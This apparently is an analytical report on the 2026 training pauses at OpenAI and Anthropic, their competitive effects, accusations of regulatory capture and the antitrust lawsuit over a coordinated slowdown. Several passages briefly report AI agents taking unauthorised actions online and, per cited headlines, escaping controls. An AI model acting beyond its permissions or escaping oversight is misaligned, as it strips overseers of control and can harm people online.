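| Company | What stopped | For how long | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models | Two weeks from late July; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Partly on 8 August, more fully on 18 August |
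| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, after incidents reported in late July | About 1 September |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | 25 September |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 30 November |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, comes after pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. OpenAI kept smaller training runs and evaluations going during its first halt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. So the interruption was smaller than "two weeks" suggests for the company as a whole, but larger for its biggest project.

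OpenAI also delayed the wider release of a model called Astra, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (8 August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability as one reason for slowing down.

Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks, while OpenAI's lasted two.

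OpenAI halted training a second time after another incident, on 20 September, exposed a gap in its new controls (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company restarted on 1 October and barred its frontier models from the internet during training, so the halt lasted at most 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, dates the incident to 2 September, in which case the halt could have lasted longer.

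Anthropic's delay in November is different because it followed no particular incident. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they do what people intend. Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects.

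The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the late release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 kept models from customers, so a company could lose sales while its research continued. A training halt instead interrupts research while sales continue, at least until the company runs out of new models to sell.

### Did anyone gain ground?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers. It had launched Astra by 11 September, about a month after news of the delay, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The company was short of computing power, and a training halt may have helped by freeing chips to serve customers.

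Customers also had little chance to react to the pauses. Anthropic disclosed its summer halt weeks after the incidents that led to it, and OpenAI gave its full account after its two-week pause had ended. Customers buy finished models, so they would notice a halt only if the next model arrived late or was worse than a rival's.

A follower couldn't have gained much in the time available. If it improves by 25 points a year, it gains about one point in two weeks and three in six weeks, compared with a gap of 20 points. A change that small could easily be hidden by differences between tests.

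The same problem affects METR's data. If Anthropic had made no progress for four weeks, it would have lost about 8 percent of a year's progress, and METR's estimate would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.75, well within the range of uncertainty. Its halt was only partial, so the true effect was probably smaller. Both companies stopped some of their training in the summer, and in September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly then.

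Investors had more warning of Anthropic's second delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced it, according to ABC News. A shareholder who expected the delay to give OpenAI the market would have sold. But one day's rise can't show why investors bought. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news could have moved them. Amodei's essay also proposed new laws for the whole industry, so some buyers may have liked the prospect of rules that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

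Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He would know, but he also has an interest in saying so. Anthropic still grew faster than OpenAI, so whatever it gave up did not keep it from staying near the front.

### From two weeks to several years

Each pause in 2026 ended, or was due to end, long before a follower could catch up with the leader, which is when a cap would matter most to competition. The follower in the earlier example needs 9.6 months to match a leader that has stopped. Until then, it cannot offer customers an equally good product, so no one can learn how many of them would switch.

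A short halt also leaves a company with earlier work to release. OpenAI could release Astra in September because it had built most of the model before it stopped. After a year without training, a leading company would have nothing new to release, and its customers would have had time to compare it with its competitors.

Some supporters of a slowdown want much more than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. OpenAI's two-week halt was too short to force new decisions about funding or chip orders. During a five-year pause, investors would have to decide whether to keep funding a start-up barred from training anything better, and chip orders would come up for renewal.

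The companies also chose when to stop, what to stop and when to restart, and they presumably chose halts that would not hurt them much. If a law required pauses, a company might have to stop in the middle of its most important training run, and a regulator would decide when it could resume. OpenAI and Anthropic also probably stopped at overlapping times, so neither is a good comparison for the other.

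Most importantly, neither company's halt bound anyone else. A start-up or a Chinese laboratory could keep training during the halts, as it could under a cap that only the leaders had reached. The fear that a pause protects incumbents is mainly about a freeze that also stops followers, and no company has yet been through one. The halts can't show how such a freeze would affect a start-up's funding, or whether customers would stay with the leader because nobody was allowed to build anything better.

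The pauses give some idea of how many staff it takes to meet a higher safety standard. Besides the 100 or so people it reassigned in November, Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan. A start-up with 100 employees couldn't reassign that many people. If a general pause ended only for companies that reached the same standard, the largest ones might well restart first.

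Anthropic's current delay could become a better test. Amodei says the company will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. A longer delay makes it more likely that a rival will release a clearly better model first. If one does, Anthropic's sales would show how many customers it loses.

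## Who supports and opposes a pause, and the antitrust dispute

Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but it also wants limits that would bind its rivals. Critics suspect that leading AI companies ask for regulation because it would protect them. Four customers have sued these companies, alleging that they agreed among themselves to slow down, without any regulation.

### Accusations of capture

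In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He wrote on social media that if campaigns to frighten governments about AI succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". That year Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson argued against licensing AI because they expected a licensing agency to keep newcomers out and fall under the industry's influence. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

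All four men were talking about licences, state laws or limits on open models, which can bind entrants as well as leaders. The critics in Allyn's report for NPR object instead to a slowdown among the largest companies. In the example with a leader at 100 points and a follower at 80, that slowdown helps the follower, so the critics still need to explain how it would hurt smaller firms. The largest companies might agree on safety standards and then persuade Congress to impose them on everyone. Or the smaller firms that suffer might be customers, which build products on the leaders' models and would wait longer for better ones.

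Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. In a real race, the cars also bunch up. The leader keeps first place but loses its gap, so its rivals have a better chance once the race resumes.

The critics have interests of their own. LeCun defended open-weight models while he worked at Meta, which was giving them away, and he has since left to start an AI company. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question whether some companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture, because the accusations seem to serve the companies' own interests.

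Opponents of regulation also disagree about whom it would hurt. Sacks thought that Anthropic was using regulation to get ahead. Trump asked in September 2026 why AI leaders would want rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Either could be right about some rule, but the same rule is unlikely both to help Anthropic get ahead and to bankrupt the AI leaders who want it.

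### Anthropic's share sale

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A cynic would say he wanted to protect the lead that investors were about to pay for. If every frontier company slowed down, Anthropic could spend less on AI development without falling behind.

But a company about to sell shares doesn't usually say that its main product is becoming dangerous and should improve more slowly. The essay also followed a summer in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online, which would explain the timing just as well.

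Anthropic announced the delay to its next model on 30 November, eleven days after the share sale. The shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to dislike the news, but the timing still looks convenient if the company expected them to. The dates are consistent with either sincere or calculated motives, and Anthropic's leaders could have had both.

### What 17 experts said about industry influence

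Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy, which is hard to document because so much of it happens in private. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts, mostly in the United States, and asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy. Two of the experts were current or former congressional staffers, and the rest worked in research, think tanks, advocacy or philanthropy. The study's definition of regulatory capture includes lobbying for weaker rules as well as for rules that keep newcomers out.

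| Channel | Interviews that named it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Tell officials that regulation would lose a race with China, or promote their own safety practices as the model for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately, or invite them to dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Fund research centres, or supply computing power that universities can't afford |
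| Managing information | 9 | Withhold facts about training data and publicise flattering uses |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Shape policy indirectly through news coverage |

Most interviewees didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

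The first reason is out of date. Anthropic has since turned a profit and gone public, so it has a business worth protecting. The second still applies to a start-up trying to reach the frontier, but it doesn't help a small company that adapts existing models and could never afford an expensive licence.

A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might also want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while competitors have to catch up. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators fits this description, because Anthropic had already committed to having them. But a company that sincerely believed in outside evaluation would do the same, and the requirement would fall on large rivals rather than start-ups.

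The study's seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common a view is, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. They also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, so their accounts of companies' motives were second-hand. The interviews took place more than two years before the pacing proposals.

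### Supporters with nothing to sell

Many people who want to stop or slow AI development have no stake in the leading companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block development of more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the court blocked only those five companies, other developers could keep training models and catch up.

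Six days later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its commitments to unilateral pauses. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. A movement that existed to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to attack it the day before its share sale. But the signatories included people who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for a pause.

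Entrants can gain from a pause too. Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter the same month he incorporated xAI to compete with OpenAI. A cap at OpenAI's level would have given his new company time to catch up. He had also been warning about AI for years, so his motive is as hard to determine as Amodei's.

### Companies that fought the rules

Leading AI companies have often opposed safety laws, which suggests that they don't expect those laws to protect them. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

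That is good evidence that leaders don't welcome every safety rule. It is weaker evidence that they don't want protection, because the bill applied mainly to them, and Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents will oppose such rules.

Wei and colleagues describe similar lobbying in Europe, where companies tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening an exemption for open-source ones. Entrants lobbied too, including Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of the start-up Mistral, who sought a provision that would have exempted it. A higher threshold and a wider exemption could help competition, even if the companies asking for them cared only about their own costs.

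Companies also lobby against each other, so the incumbents don't share a single position on AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side.

Companies and trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. They also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a chief executive's essay may be a poor guide to what the company's lobbyists are asking for.

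### What a motive can tell us

The effect of a pause or speed limit on competition depends on its rules, not on the motives of whoever proposed it. Even if Amodei wanted a speed limit purely to protect Anthropic's profits, a follower at 80 points could still close the gap if the limit bound only frontier companies. If every developer had to stop where it is, the follower would stay behind, even if the rule came from a well-meaning campaigner with no money at stake.

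A company's motives can still help legislators decide what to check. Companies know their own costs, so if an incumbent lobbies hard for one clause, legislators have reason to ask how it would affect a smaller rival. They could then drop that clause and keep the rest. Motives also matter when companies supply the facts, because outsiders can't easily check a laboratory's account of how dangerous its unreleased models are. That is a reason to want independent evaluators, whether a company says its models are dangerous or safe.

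### Why rivals may not agree to do less

Two bakeries supply a town with 1,000 loaves a day. If they agree to bake only 800, the price rises and both may earn more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements like this. Courts usually judge agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for it.

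In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this second category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The companies might answer that they would still sell as many subscriptions and would only improve their products more slowly, but authorities have objected to that kind of agreement too. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made products worse for the public, whereas an AI pause is meant to make them safer, but the cases show that slowing development can count as restricting competition.

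The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers resume work once they have dealt with the danger.

In the loosest version of a pause, each company decides for itself whether to stop. This raises little legal concern because there is no agreement, but a company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop. In the strictest version, the companies sign a contract to pause, which is the version most at risk of being ruled illegal per se. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one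 company's failed test would still restrict another company's products.

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. If inspections let rivals learn each other's release dates and spending plans, the rivals could also use that information to avoid competing on price.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

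Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times what subscribers lost).

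The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's 12 September essay as an offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees, which mentioned competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

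Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs say the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

Altman may have been referring to safety work rather than a slowdown. His full sentence, which Huamani quotes, was about beginning "the work of providing this confidence", and it came after he had welcomed consistent federal safety requirements. Companies can discuss how to test models without agreeing to build them more slowly. None of the public replies set a speed, a date or a penalty, so the companies can argue that they shared an opinion without making a deal. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell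 Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because rivals may behave alike without one. Private records of the weeks of work that Lehane described could matter more than anything posted online, but the plaintiffs will probably get them only if the judge lets the case proceed.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. If a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $1 less each month, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and treble damages would be $360 million. But METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as in earlier years, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a jury that the models would have improved even faster without the alleged agreement. An injunction might be easier to justify, since a court can stop an illegal agreement before it does much damage.

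The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Courts often take months to decide whether a complaint like this is strong enough to proceed, and it is unclear how far this case had got by early December.

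It also matters that customers, rather than a start-up, brought the case. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court said that competitors can't claim damages for a conspiracy to raise prices, because they stand to gain from it. The same logic applies to a start-up whose larger rivals agree to pause development. A start-up would have a better case if the leading companies had agreed to keep it out of the market, for example by denying it chips.

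### Safety as a defence

American courts have been unreceptive to the argument that competition is dangerous. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was bad for the public.

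The AI companies would first have to persuade a court to consider their reasons for a pause. They might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football. The Court repeated that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it considered the justifications under the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had limited the broadcasts, still lost. The comparison would also be difficult for AI companies because they have sold competing models for years without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

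Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never bought anything from the companies. An engineer's client, by contrast, can hire someone else. But any such ruling would come only after years of litigation, so a company's lawyers may advise against an agreement that a court would probably uphold. Felstead thinks this harms safety, though he doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies.

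### What changes when the government is involved

If Congress required frontier companies to stop at a certain level of capability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

Companies can legally ask for such a law together. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in the *Noerr* case that railroads hadn't broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for rules that would hurt truckers, even if they intended to hurt them. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accept that AI companies may lobby for regulation or for an exemption.

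If four leading AI companies privately agreed to pause development, they might break the law, even though their competitors could catch up. But the same four could legally lobby for a mandatory pause that also stops their competitors. Antitrust law offers little protection against companies entrenching themselves this way, so new entrants would have to rely on legislators to reject such a pause.

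Encouragement from officials isn't enough to protect a private agreement from antitrust law. Oil companies accused of fixing prices in the 1930s argued that the government had known about and approved their buying programme, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that tacit approval gave them no immunity. So a president couldn't make a slowdown legal just by praising it. The White House Accord carries less legal risk because its audits don't require anyone to develop or sell less.

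The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect work on AI safety. Guidance would reduce the chance of a federal case, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

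Congress has created narrower protection before. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement between competitors and give those who follow it a legal defence. In 2020 it used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. The purpose was to get more equipment to the public, so it isn't obvious that the act could cover an agreement to develop AI more slowly.

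Some people who favour regulating AI would oppose a new antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has proposed licensing advanced models, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate without antitrust limits. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition.

According to Siegler, Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders have endorsed it. Private standards can be useful, but incumbents have abused them. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited new members to an American fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic pipe. The steel-pipe makers argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire, and won by four votes. A plastic-pipe maker sued Allied Tube, the largest of the steel-pipe makers, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to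 treat the vote as protected lobbying. If leading AI companies controlled the votes in a standards body, they could exclude open-weight models in a similar way, whether or not they were right about the danger.
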